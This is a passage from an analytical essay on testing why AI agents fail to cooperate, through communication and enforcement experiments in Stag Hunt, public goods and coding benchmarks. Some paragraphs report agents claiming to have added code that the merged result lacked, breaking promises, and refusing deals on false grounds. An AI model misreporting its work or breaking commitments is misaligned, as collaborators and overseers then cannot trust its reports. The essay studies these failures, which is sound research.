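This condition is harder to meet with more partners, because all of them have to join. If each of three partners joins independently with probability q, then p = q³, and q must exceed the cube root of 0.3, or about 0.67. In a group of ten with the same payoffs, q would have to exceed about 0.87. A player that estimates q at 0.6 would hunt stag with one partner, for an expected payoff of 6, but would hunt hare with three, because stag is then worth only 10 × 0.6³ ≈ 2.2. If it hears the other three announce "stag" and raises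 its estimate for each to 0.9, stag is worth about 7.3 and the player joins the hunt, although the game's payoffs haven't changed.

All this depends on the player believing the announcements. Farrell's case for believing them is that a player who says "stag" and is believed will want to hunt stag, since joining three stag hunters yields 10 and deserting them yields 3. Game theorists call such a message self-committing. If everyone reasons this way, the messages lead them to the better of the two equilibria. But cheap talk also allows what *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) calls babbling equilibria, in which everybody ignores the messages, so nobody has a reason to put information in them.

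Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, raised a sharper objection. In his two-player example, each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A player that plans to hunt hare, perhaps because it distrusts its partner, still prefers the partner to hunt stag, since that raises its payoff from 7 to 8. It will therefore announce "stag", just as a player that plans to hunt stag would, so the announcement carries no information about its plan. Farrell and Rabin granted that the argument had force, but suspected that talk would still help a good deal in getting both players to hunt stag.

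The objection is weaker in the four-player game above, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by misleading them. Whether adding communication can reveal a coordination failure therefore depends partly on what a hare hunter gets when its partner hunts stag, which an experimenter might not think to check.

### Human players with and without messages

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, had people play a two-person Stag Hunt. Stag earned a player 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise, while hare always earned 800, so stag was the better choice only if a player was more than 80 percent sure their partner would choose it too. Without messages, pairs never both chose stag in the later rounds. Both chose stag 53 percent of the time when one player could announce an intended action, and 91 percent of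 the time when both could.

The gap between 53 and 91 makes sense if doubt was the problem. With one-way messages, the sender hears nothing back and has to guess whether the receiver believed the announcement, so an unsure sender may choose hare after saying "stag". When both players send messages, each hears what the other intends to do.

Hare paid the same in that experiment whatever the partner did, so Aumann's objection hardly applied. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested one-way messages in a game where it did apply. Messages still produced a lot of coordination on the better equilibrium when senders wrote them before choosing an action, but they worked less well when senders chose first. People who write the message first seem to treat it as a plan, whereas a sender who has already chosen hare can use it only to influence the partner, which is the case Aumann had in mind.

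Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, reached a conclusion closer to Aumann's. They compared games with different payoffs and found that messages moved play towards the better equilibrium, but that agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred one choice by their partner. Duffy and Feltovich (2002), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared messages with seeing what the partner had done in the previous round. Both made cooperation and coordination more likely, and which helped more depended on the game. Showing agents one another's past choices is therefore another way to test for doubt, and is useful when there is reason to think they will not believe messages.

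Communication also helps less when the players' gains are unequal. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found that communication improved efficiency when both players benefited from the better equilibrium. Otherwise its effect was limited, whether one player or both announced their intentions. This fits the theory, because messages help by removing doubt about what the other player will do, and that doubt is not what holds back a player that gains nothing from the better equilibrium.

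The participants in all these games could read the payoffs in advance. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* describes a Stag Hunt in which people had to learn the payoffs through repeated play, and talking helped there too. It is harder to say why, because partners who talk can reassure each other but can also help each other discover that hunting stag together pays more. The second effect would address ignorance of the payoffs rather than doubt about the partner.

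### Choosing the channel and the outcome

For an assurance problem, the human results favour letting everybody speak, though a single speaker may do better in a Battle of the Sexes, where two announcements can clash. It is harder to decide how much the agents may say. An agent limited to a single word can state an intention and little else, so if the word helps, the experimenter has a fair idea why. Free text is closer to how people and software agents work together, but it also lets them explain the rules, make promises or appeal to fairness, and any of these could produce an improvement.

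Free text can also reduce cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports one-shot games between language-model agents with assigned personalities. In the Stag Hunt, messages appeared to lower cooperation when the two agents had different personalities, while in Snowdrift (also called Chicken) they had no discernible effect. A drop in stag hunting after adding communication therefore doesn't rule out a coordination failure, because the messages may have given each agent new reasons to doubt a partner whose personality was unlike its own.

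Only the first round of a repeated game measures the effect of a message by itself, because in later rounds the agents have also learned from what the others did. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four language models play the 10, 3 and 0 game for five rounds, with each broadcasting one word before every choice. In the 20 baseline games, which had no planted deceivers and no limits on who saw which message, 98 percent of individual choices in the first round were stag, falling to 91 percent in the second and about 85 percent by the fifth. The agents could talk in every round, so the decline must come from experience, most likely from the few hunts that had already failed.

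Over all five rounds of those same games, 89 percent of individual choices were stag, but all four players hunted stag together in only 77 percent of rounds, and the average payoff was 8.0 out of 10. Individual choices can be badly misleading when success requires every player to hunt stag. If exactly one player in each group hunted hare every time, 75 percent of choices would be stag, but no group would ever catch a stag. Payoffs, or the share of rounds in which the whole group succeeds, are safer measures for diagnosis.

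### One word among four language models

Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, compared play with and without communication in the same four-player game over three rounds. They tested mixed groups of four open-weight models, from the Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, as well as groups made up of same-family pairs. When communication was allowed, each player broadcast one non-binding word to the whole group before choosing.

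Mixed groups never cooperated in silence. With talk, they cooperated 48.3 percent of the time, according to the abstract in the published conference proceedings. Groups of same-family pairs cooperated 52.2 percent of the time in silence and, in that same version, stayed near 50 percent with talk. Taken at face value, one word closed about half the gap to full cooperation for mixed groups and none of it for same-family groups, so something other than doubt would have to explain why the same-family groups failed.

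But another version of the same paper gives 96.7 percent for the mixed groups and 100 percent for the same-family pairs, and El Mir and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with it, cite 96.7 percent. The payoffs show that this version is right. With communication, players in the groups of same-family pairs averaged 30.0 points over three rounds, up from 17.9 without it. A player can earn at most 10 points in a round, and only when all four players hunt stag, so every group must have hunted stag in every round. Their cooperation rate was therefore 100 percent, not 50.

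The lower figures are half the higher ones, most likely because of a counting error. Each round with talk has a message stage and an action stage. If the analysis divided the number of cooperative actions by the number of stages, it would have halved the rate in the talk arm without changing the silent arm's rate. This explanation fits the percentages well, since 47 out of 90 rounds is 52.2 percent, 87 out of 90 rounds is 96.7 percent, and 87 out of 180 stages is 48.3 percent. With the corrected figures, talk closed 97 percent of the gap for mixed groups and all of it for the others, so same-family pairs no longer appear resistant.

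The content of the messages supports the diagnosis of a coordination failure. "Stag" made up 73 percent of the messages in cooperative rounds, so each player could see several others announce the choice it was unsure about. Words such as "together" and "cooperate" worked less well, perhaps because they do not name an action.

Even so, the two arms differed in more than the word players could send. In both arms, the prompt for choosing an action describes hare as "the safe, low-risk outcome". But players in the silent arm are asked to analyse the trade-off between risk and reward, while those in the talk arm are asked whether the others' words signal cooperation or a trick. The message prompt also gives players the goal of sending something that will help them coordinate. The talk arm's instructions therefore emphasise risk less and coordination more, and either change could have pushed players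 towards stag without any reassurance from the others. The wording probably doesn't account for the whole effect of nearly 100 points, but we can't tell from this experiment how much it contributed.

El Mir and colleagues' result of 77 percent is the closest to a replication of the talk arm, since they used the same four model families and payoffs. Their 95 percent interval, 64 to 90 percent, excludes the talk arm's 96.7 percent. Their models played five rounds instead of three, and the decline over rounds would account for part of the difference. One word is evidently enough to get these models to choose stag, but less reliably than the 96.7 percent result implies.

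### When contributing costs nothing

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested communication in a public goods game. Four players each start a round with 20 tokens and decide how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides it equally among the four. A player gets back m/4 tokens for each token it contributes, while the group gets m.

With a multiplier of 1.6, a player recovers 0.4 of each token contributed and loses 0.6, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy in a single round. The group gains 0.6 per token. This is a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and according to the earlier table, talk should have no effect. But talk raised contributions and lowered payoffs. The higher contributions cannot themselves have lowered the average payoff, because each token contributed increases the group's total. Punishment could explain the loss. In the version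 of the game that allows it, a player can spend one token to take three from another player, which destroys four tokens, and a few rounds of this could cancel the gain from contributions. Whatever caused the loss, an experimenter would conclude that talk had helped or backfired depending on whether they recorded only contributions or only payoffs.

With a multiplier of 4.0, the results look much more like a coordination failure. Madmoun and Lahlou ran this version, with punishment, on three now old OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. When the models could communicate, the cooperation rate rose from 0 to 100 percent and the average payoff rose from 192.1 to 480.0. Madmoun and Lahlou take this as evidence that social dilemmas remain hard for advanced models that cannot communicate.

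However, with four players and a multiplier of 4.0, a player gets back exactly one token for each one it contributes, and each of the other three also gets a token. No player can gain by holding back, so this is no longer a social dilemma, and the failure to cooperate without communication cannot be defection by agents that understood the payoffs. It isn't quite a Stag Hunt either, because a stag hunter who expects the others to join does strictly better by joining them, whereas a player here earns the same whatever it contributes, at least until somebody punishes it. The game is closer to the information-sharing task of Yadav and colleagues, where sending a piece of information also left the sender's earnings unchanged. Talk may have given indifferent agents a reason to choose the generous option. It may also have corrected a mistake, if the silent agents had recognised a public goods game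 and assumed, without calculating the payoffs, that they would earn more by free-riding.

The results at the two multipliers suggest that temptation limited the effect of talk at 1.6. Silent agents still failed at 4.0, where the temptation was gone, and only removing the temptation and allowing talk together produced full cooperation, as one would expect if both causes were at work. But the models also differed, since the games at 4.0 used OpenAI's models and the main experiments used open-weight ones. Running the same models with and without talk at both multipliers would separate the effect of the multiplier from that of the models. Testing a multiplier slightly below 4 would be even more informative, because it would leave a small private cost and show whether talk can overcome it.

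### Agents that talk and still fail

If communication helps agents cooperate in a Stag Hunt, doubt about whether the others would cooperate is a good explanation for their failure without it. We learn much less if communication doesn't help, as a large experiment with coding agents shows.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add its own feature to the same program, working in a separate copy that its partner could not see. Software then merged the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeded if the result passed the tests for both features. The researchers had written a joint solution for every group of features, so success was always possible. An agent could not get its feature accepted by spoiling its partner's, so it had little reason to defect.

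Each pair of agents worked with and without a tool for sending free-text messages at any time. A single agent also attempted both features, as a competence check. The table gives success rates in percent. The last two columns include only successes from an ordinary merge, before the software tried to repair any conflicts.

| Model | One agent, both features | Silent pair | Talking pair | Silent pair, ordinary merge | Talking pair, ordinary merge |
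|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 13.9 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 27.3 | 25.9 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.9 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 21.6 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

A single GPT-5 agent completed almost half the tasks and a pair completed little more than a quarter, so programming ability does not explain the whole failure. Adding communication recovered none of the gap. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the recovered share was slightly negative, and Khatua and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for any model. The problem still seems to be a coordination failure, because the agents had compatible goals and could not see each other's work, even though the simple logic of remedy tests would rule one out.

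The last two columns partly explain the puzzle. With ordinary merges, talk raised GPT-5's success rate by 6.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 4.4. When an ordinary merge did not pass the tests, the software tried keeping both agents' lines, and then used a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. These repairs added 14 points for silent GPT-5 pairs but only 7.5 for talking ones. Talking agents had avoided conflicting edits, and the software repaired the conflicts of many silent pairs that hadn't. Both arms therefore already had a remedy for conflicting edits, so avoiding them through talk gave no further benefit.

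The agents still had to agree on how the code should behave, but they seldom discussed it. In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items in a list. The first was adding an option to treat upper-case and lower-case letters as different, and the second was adding an option to reverse the order. The first option should have been off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The second agent included the first agent's option in its own version and reported that it was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

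Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate on where to edit but neglect what to build. Their prompt may have encouraged this. It repeatedly instructs agents to avoid merge conflicts by specifying exact files and line numbers, but includes no instruction to agree on default values or on how the two features should interact. Agents that followed the prompt closely would have had the same conversation about the list function that these two had. The null result may therefore be partly due to how the agents were instructed to use the channel.

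Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had failed. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26 percent the agents did not convey what mattered or left a question unanswered. Only the last group failed to communicate in the ordinary sense. The agents gained nothing by breaking their promises, even though doing so looks like defection. One agent promised to add a check at a particular place and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code had no such check. Fining an agent might not help if it thinks it has kept its promise.

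### Checking that the channel carried anything

The CooperBench result holds on other tasks too. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested pairs of coding agents on 155 tasks in which two developers, each unaware of the other, had asked for changes to the same program. On tasks where the two changes needed the same lines of code, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for two agents working in parallel. On tasks where the two changes had to share an interface, the figures were 86 and 57 percent. Telling each agent that it had a partner did not help significantly, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents generally wrote about the right topics, but they read messages late or never, or agreed on a design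 and then did not follow it.

Sometimes agents don't use a channel they are given. In the main experiment of *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could leave notes for each other in a shared store, and they never succeeded jointly without coordinating. Models differed more in whether they wrote notes than in whether they read them. In the earlier runs that the experiment set out to replicate, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 50 of 50 cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in 40 of 40, so capability alone doesn't explain the difference. An experimenter who looked only at success rates would conclude that the store couldn't help Claude Sonnet 5, when the model had hardly used it.

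When adding communication doesn't improve cooperation, this is evidence against a coordination failure only if the agents sent relevant messages, read them in time, and then did what they said they would. The experimenter can usually check this in the message log and the record of actions. If the agents did all three and still failed to cooperate, the experimenter has good reason to look for a temptation or a dispute.

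If the agents did not share the necessary information over the channel, the experimenter can put it directly into each agent's prompt. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) did this with a plan that told agents about a change elsewhere in the code that they had to adapt to. Every model scored 0.00 without the plan, but with it the frontier models scored 1.00 and a small model scored 0.60. The frontier models had lacked only the information, while the small model also had a competence problem, since its remaining errors came from careless edits and unfinished work. If the experimenters had offered a chat channel instead and seen no improvement, they could not have told whether the agents lacked information or competence.

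Another option is to change how the agents work together while keeping the model and the tasks the same. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising teams of agents, reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. A single agent solved 26 of them, two agents under the benchmark's standard arrangement solved 13, and two agents working under Relic solved 28. The developers were testing their own system, and it changes a good deal besides communication, so the result does not show which change raised the score. It does show that two copies of this model can work together on these tasks more successfully than they did under the standard arrangement.

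Small gains from communication need the same scrutiny as null results. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan physical tasks together, agents that planned separately succeeded 36.7 percent of the time without communication and 39.6 percent with it. A single planner that saw everything succeeded 48.0 percent of the time. If that is the ceiling, communication closed about a quarter of the gap. The rest could remain because messages left out important information, or because agents could not combine the information even when they had it.

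Supplying a plan from outside would help separate these possibilities only if the agents have no reason to disagree about the plan. Suppose two developers want incompatible defaults for the same function. If the plan specifies one of those defaults, each agent learns what the other will do, but the dispute is also settled in one developer's favor. An improvement would then be equally good evidence for a bargaining failure or a coordination failure.

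## Adding enforcement to test for defection

Agents that have exchanged the right messages may still fail to cooperate because one of them earns more by defecting while the others cooperate. To test for this, an experimenter adds enforcement that removes the gain from defecting and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. If the agents then cooperate, the gain was probably what stopped them. But enforcement can also produce cooperation in a Stag Hunt, where no agent gains by defecting while the others cooperate, so a positive result is much more convincing when communication has already been tried and failed.

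### Three remedies with one name

Experimenters use the word "enforcement" for at least three different changes. Suppose each farmer would rather leave the digging to the other. The village council could fine any farmer who hasn't dug half a channel by March. Or the farmers could pay a contractor in advance to dig according to a plan once both have signed it. Or each could leave money with a bank, which pays it to the other farmer for every metre he digs.

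The fine requires no agreement between the farmers, but the council has to know what they ought to do. Similarly, an experimenter who fines a named action must already have identified the cooperative outcome, and reveals it to the agents by imposing the fine. This hardly matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents can see which action is cooperative. In a negotiation with several good outcomes, fining the agents for choosing any outcome except one would also determine which one they get.

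With automatic execution, the agents choose the outcome themselves. The contractor digs whatever channel the farmers have agreed on, and neither can back out. But if they want different routes, they sign nothing and the contractor doesn't dig. A null result could therefore mean either that nobody was tempted to defect or that there was no agreement to execute.

Payments conditional on actions change what each action earns. If the agents set the amounts themselves, the payments can both deter defection and divide the gains. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agent 1 can either earn 1 for itself or earn nothing and produce 10 for agent 2. Without payments, agent 1 takes the 1. If agent 2 commits to paying 5 for the other action, both end up with 5. But any payment between 1 and 10 would leave both better off, so the agents may have to haggle over the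 amount before a payment can enforce cooperation.

### How large a fine has to be

In a symmetrical dilemma for two agents, let R be what each gets if both cooperate, P what each gets if both defect, T what a lone defector gets and S what a lone cooperator gets. Defecting gains an agent T − R if the other cooperates and P − S if the other defects. A fine on defecting makes cooperation dominant only if it exceeds both gains. A fine that exceeds only one of them produces a different game, depending on which one it exceeds.

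| R, T, P, S | T − R | P − S | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 | Below 2: still a Prisoner's Dilemma | Between 2 and 4: Snowdrift | Above 4: cooperating is dominant |
| 6, 7, 4, 0 | 1 | 4 | Below 1: still a Prisoner's Dilemma | Between 1 and 4: Stag Hunt | Above 4: cooperating is dominant |

The first row is the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far. A fine of 3 turns it into Snowdrift, also called Chicken. If neither agent has a reason to be the one that gives way, each cooperates with probability one half, so both cooperate only a quarter of the time.

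In the second row, a lone defector gains only 1, but a lone cooperator loses 4. A fine of 2 reduces the lone defector's payoff from 7 to 5, which is less than the 6 for mutual cooperation, so an agent no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator. Two defectors now get 2 each, which is still better than the 0 for cooperating alone. This is a Stag Hunt, and an agent should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above two thirds. Agents used to seeing each other defect would probably keep defecting, and the experimenter would see no improvement. That would be a false negative, because defection was dominant before the fine, and the fine replaced that problem with a coordination problem that produces the same behavior.

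The two gains can also be equal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma in *CoopEval*, defecting adds 1 to an agent's payoff whatever the other agent does, so a fine either leaves the dilemma in place or removes it, with no other game in between. This makes the game convenient for testing enforcement.

An agent that cares about its average payoff responds to the fine it expects to pay. If the experimenter fines only half of all defections, a fine of 6 has the same effect on this agent as a fine of 3 on every defection, which again turns the first dilemma into Snowdrift. A description of the remedy is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the size of the fine and the chance of detection.

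The experimenter also has to decide whether to subtract fines from the agents' payoffs. In the Snowdrift example, the baseline is 2 and the ceiling is 6. Agents average 4.5 each before fines and 3 after them, so the recovered share is 62.5 percent before fines and 25 percent after. In the Stag Hunt example, two agents that keep defecting earn 4 each before the fine, as they did without enforcement, and 2 after it. Subtracting the fine gives a recovered share of −100 percent, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. Payoffs before fines are better for diagnosis, while payoffs after fines show whether the agents are better off.

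A payment from one agent to the other avoids this problem because one gains what the other loses. Suppose a lone defector in the first dilemma must pay the cooperator 3. This again makes the game Snowdrift, and each agent again cooperates half the time, but each agent's average payoff is now 4.5.

### Four mechanisms in the same dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language models. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each player to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. Every combination of players met three times in each game under each mechanism, except under reputation, where partners changed from round to round.

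The players faced four dilemmas. The first two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other by one step, so both should end up at 2, although they would earn 5 each if both charged 5. In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, which a partner multiplies and then either shares or keeps.

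Each mechanism adds something to the single game. With repetition, the same players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round, and they see their recent history. With reputation, partners change every round, but each player sees a record of its new partner's past actions. With mediation, a player can let a third party act for it under a published rule, such as "cooperate if everybody has delegated to me, and otherwise defect". With contracts, players agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

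The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everybody defected and 1 means everybody cooperated. The figures for single games are rescaled from the average payoffs. The reputation column uses the simpler of two versions of the record.

| Game | No mechanism | Reputation | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
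| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust Game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| All four | 0.072 | 0.321 | 0.587 | 0.695 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the old GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. From that baseline, contracts closed about 79 percent of the gap to full cooperation, mediation 67 percent and repetition 55 percent. Cooperation rose so much when the incentives changed that temptation to defect is the natural explanation for the original failure, though the prompt had more or less guaranteed that temptation by telling the players to pursue their own points.

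The Trust Game scores have to be read differently from the rest because the joint payoff depends only on whether the investor invests. If the investor hands over the money, the two players earn 20 in total whether the partner shares it or keeps everything. A score of 0.89 therefore means that investors usually invested, but it doesn't measure how often their partners shared the money.

### Why equally good mechanisms gave different results

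Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation. If every player prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the original game, adding contracts or mediation creates an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. The same holds for repetition, and for reputation with a sufficiently detailed record, if another round is likely enough. The theorem does not exclude bad equilibria. In all four dilemmas, it remains an equilibrium for everybody to reject any contract and defect throughout, because a player who expects the others to reject a contract can't bring it into force by accepting it.

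Offering agents a means of enforcement is weaker than imposing it. A fine above 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes cooperation the only sensible action, but a contract that agents may refuse creates two equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt, and they can end up in the worse one. If a voluntary mechanism has no effect, the experimenter should check whether the agents adopted it before concluding that they were not tempted to defect.

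The mechanisms' results may differ partly because some mechanisms are riskier to try than others. A player that accepts a well-designed contract loses nothing if another player refuses, since the contract then doesn't apply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, delegating to a well-designed mediator is similarly safe, because the mediator defects on the player's behalf if the other player has not delegated. Under repetition, however, a player that opens by cooperating loses a point if its partner defects. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and the Qwen model often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game and Traveller's Dilemma, the two games in which repetition did worst.

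Some of the shortfall came from a lack of competence. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best action and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o and the Qwen model also often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and Tewolde and colleagues say this is why contracts did better than mediation. They also simulated a population that began with equal shares of the six players and in which models that earned more became more common. After 1,000 steps, the weaker players had become rare and repetition, mediation and contracts worked about equally well, each with an average payoff of at least 0.99, compared with 0.02 without a mechanism.

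Another check is to vary the strength of a mechanism. If the threat of future punishment keeps agents from defecting, cooperation should rise as another round becomes more likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score under reputation instead fell from 0.54 with a 70 percent chance of another round to 0.41 with 80 percent and 0.32 with 90 percent. Under repetition, there was no clear trend. Both mechanisms raised cooperation above the baseline, but these figures make it doubtful that the players were weighing future losses against present gains, as the theory assumes. Perhaps mentioning future rounds was enough to make them cooperate.

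### Contracts in a game without temptation

Tewolde and colleagues also ran the mechanisms on a Stag Hunt. This game works as a control because no player gains by deserting a partner who hunts stag. Two players who both hunt stag evidently earn 5 each. Players averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation.

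Contracts therefore closed half of the gap in a game where there was no defection to deter. An experimenter who didn't know the payoffs and tried only contracts could have mistaken this coordination failure for defection. It is more useful to compare contracts with reputation. Seeing a partner's record closed about 97 percent of the gap in the Stag Hunt but only 27 percent in the dilemmas, while contracts closed 50 percent in the Stag Hunt and 79 percent in the dilemmas. A record can show a doubtful player that its partner hunts stag, but in a dilemma it can also reveal a partner worth exploiting. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

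The Stag Hunt average for contracts combines large gains for two models with little or no gain for the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 3.53 to 4.75 and GPT-5.2 from 3.42 to 4.69, while GPT-4o rose only from 3.25 to 3.53 and the Qwen model stayed at about 3.5. Contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the Stag Hunt for these two weaker models, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that such models find contracts too complicated to reason about. If so, when contracts don't help a weak model, that is poor evidence that defection isn't the problem, because the model may fail to use contracts even where cooperating is easy.

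### What proposing and voting add

The payments may not be the only reason contracts succeed in the dilemmas, because the contract arm also adds steps that the baseline arm lacks. Before the game begins, each player writes a contract. The players then vote for all the proposals they approve of, with ties broken at random, and each decides whether to accept the winning contract before they choose their actions.

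The contract arm includes a form of communication, because a player that proposes to reward an action tells the others which action it thinks everybody should take. Tewolde and colleagues left cheap talk out of their comparison because defecting stays dominant whatever the players say. But talk raised contributions when Madmoun and Lahlou tried it with language models in a public goods game with much the same temptation to defect, so it may have an effect here too.

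The vote also serves some of the functions of a third party, because it selects one contract from the many that would support cooperation, some of which favor one player over another. If two players each approve only their own proposal, chance decides between them, as the coin did in the Battle of the Sexes. Tewolde and colleagues considered showing players all the proposals without a vote, but decided against it because this would have created a severe coordination problem. They therefore added a remedy for coordination and bargaining failures so that the remedy for defection could work. This makes sense if the goal is cooperation, but it makes the result harder to use as a diagnosis.

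Some of the evidence suggests that the payments matter. About 94 percent of the contracts that models proposed for the public goods game would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, and so would 81 percent of those for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Proposals for the other two games did so less often, and contracts achieved less there. This is only suggestive, because there are just four games and they differ in many other ways. A better test would keep the proposals, the vote and the acceptance but cancel the payments. If that worked nearly as well as the full mechanism, the temptation to defect was probably not the main problem. Another test would impose a good contract without letting the players propose anything.

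### Promises and contracts on a board

A contract can also make agents carry out their promises without changing the reward for each action. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) introduces a game for this called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of 16 squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. Otherwise it scores nothing.

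Versions of the game differ in how much they commit the players. In ordinary trade, players swap chips on the spot, so there is no promise to break. In the version that Wyse and colleagues mainly analyse, a player promises to pay for a certain number of its partner's later moves and can refuse when the time comes. Either version can also include binding contracts, which the players negotiate before anyone moves.

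Three kinds of contract roughly represent different forms of enforcement. A programmatic trading contract lists the squares for which each player will give the other a chip, and software transfers the chip when the partner moves there. A player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero for the whole game, so this contract combines automatic execution with a heavy penalty. In a natural-language contract, a separate model reads the original negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers that move. A points contract transfers up to 20 points from a player if that player reaches the goal, and does not control movement.

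Wyse and colleagues tested six models from 2025, each playing against a copy of itself. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32 percent of their promises on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smaller Qwen3 model. A promise counts as broken whether the player chose not to keep it or had run out of chips, so the rate mixes defection with poor planning. Models that broke more promises did not always fail more often. Llama 4 Scout broke 53 percent of its promises, yet both copies reached the goal in 71 percent of games. GPT-4.1 broke 23 percent, and both copies reached the goal in only 43 percent of games.

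The effect of contracts depended on how much the players needed each other. On independent boards, each player could reach the goal with its own chips, and all types of contract did well, as expected when there is little to enforce. On mutually dependent boards, each player needed exactly two chips from the other. Both players finished in 61 percent of these games without a contract and 79 percent with a programmatic trading contract. Since both could finish on every board, the contract closed 46 percent of the gap between 61 and 100 percent.

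The natural-language contract lowered the figure to 46 percent. It covered about as many squares as the programmatic contract, roughly 1.3 per player, and Wyse and colleagues found the model that interpreted the agreements highly accurate. But it discouraged players from cooperating further. Neither contract provided the two chips that each player needed, so players had to arrange more help during the game. They agreed on 1.4 further deals per game with the programmatic contract and half as many with the natural-language one. Players that turned down a deal often explained that their contract already covered them, which it usually did not. An experimenter who had tried only the natural-language contract would have concluded from the 46 percent figure that enforcement made things worse and that promise-breaking was not the problem.

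On asymmetric boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. The programmatic trading contract raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent on average but brought the stronger player no significant gain. If each player pays for one of the other's squares, the stronger player ends the game with as many chips as it would have had by playing alone, so it does better only if it receives more than it gives. On these boards, 49 percent of the trading contracts gave both players the same number of squares. Points contracts allowed more unequal terms, and 39 percent of those on asymmetric boards promised points to only one player.

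A contract can make an agreement secure without making it attractive to both sides. On asymmetric boards the stronger player does not gain, so the next thing to test for is bargaining failure, since harsher penalties would not improve the agreement's terms.

CT-Bench combines remedies much as *CoopEval* does. Players with contracts get up to eight turns of negotiation that the others don't, and a list of named squares is also a joint plan that both can consult throughout the game. Some of the improvement from 61 to 79 percent could have come from the planning. An experimenter could let players negotiate the same list and keep it in view, but leave each free to refuse when the partner reaches a listed square. Comparing that arm with the programmatic contract would separate the effect of enforcement from that of planning much better.

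### Agreements that nobody enforces

Agents may reach an agreement easily because they are free to break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examines negotiation and compliance separately. A customer and a supplier, usually a caterer, can exchange up to 50 rounds of proposals about prices, quantities and payment dates. They then have 11 weeks to carry out the contract, with payment and production in alternate weeks. No court or software penalises a breach.

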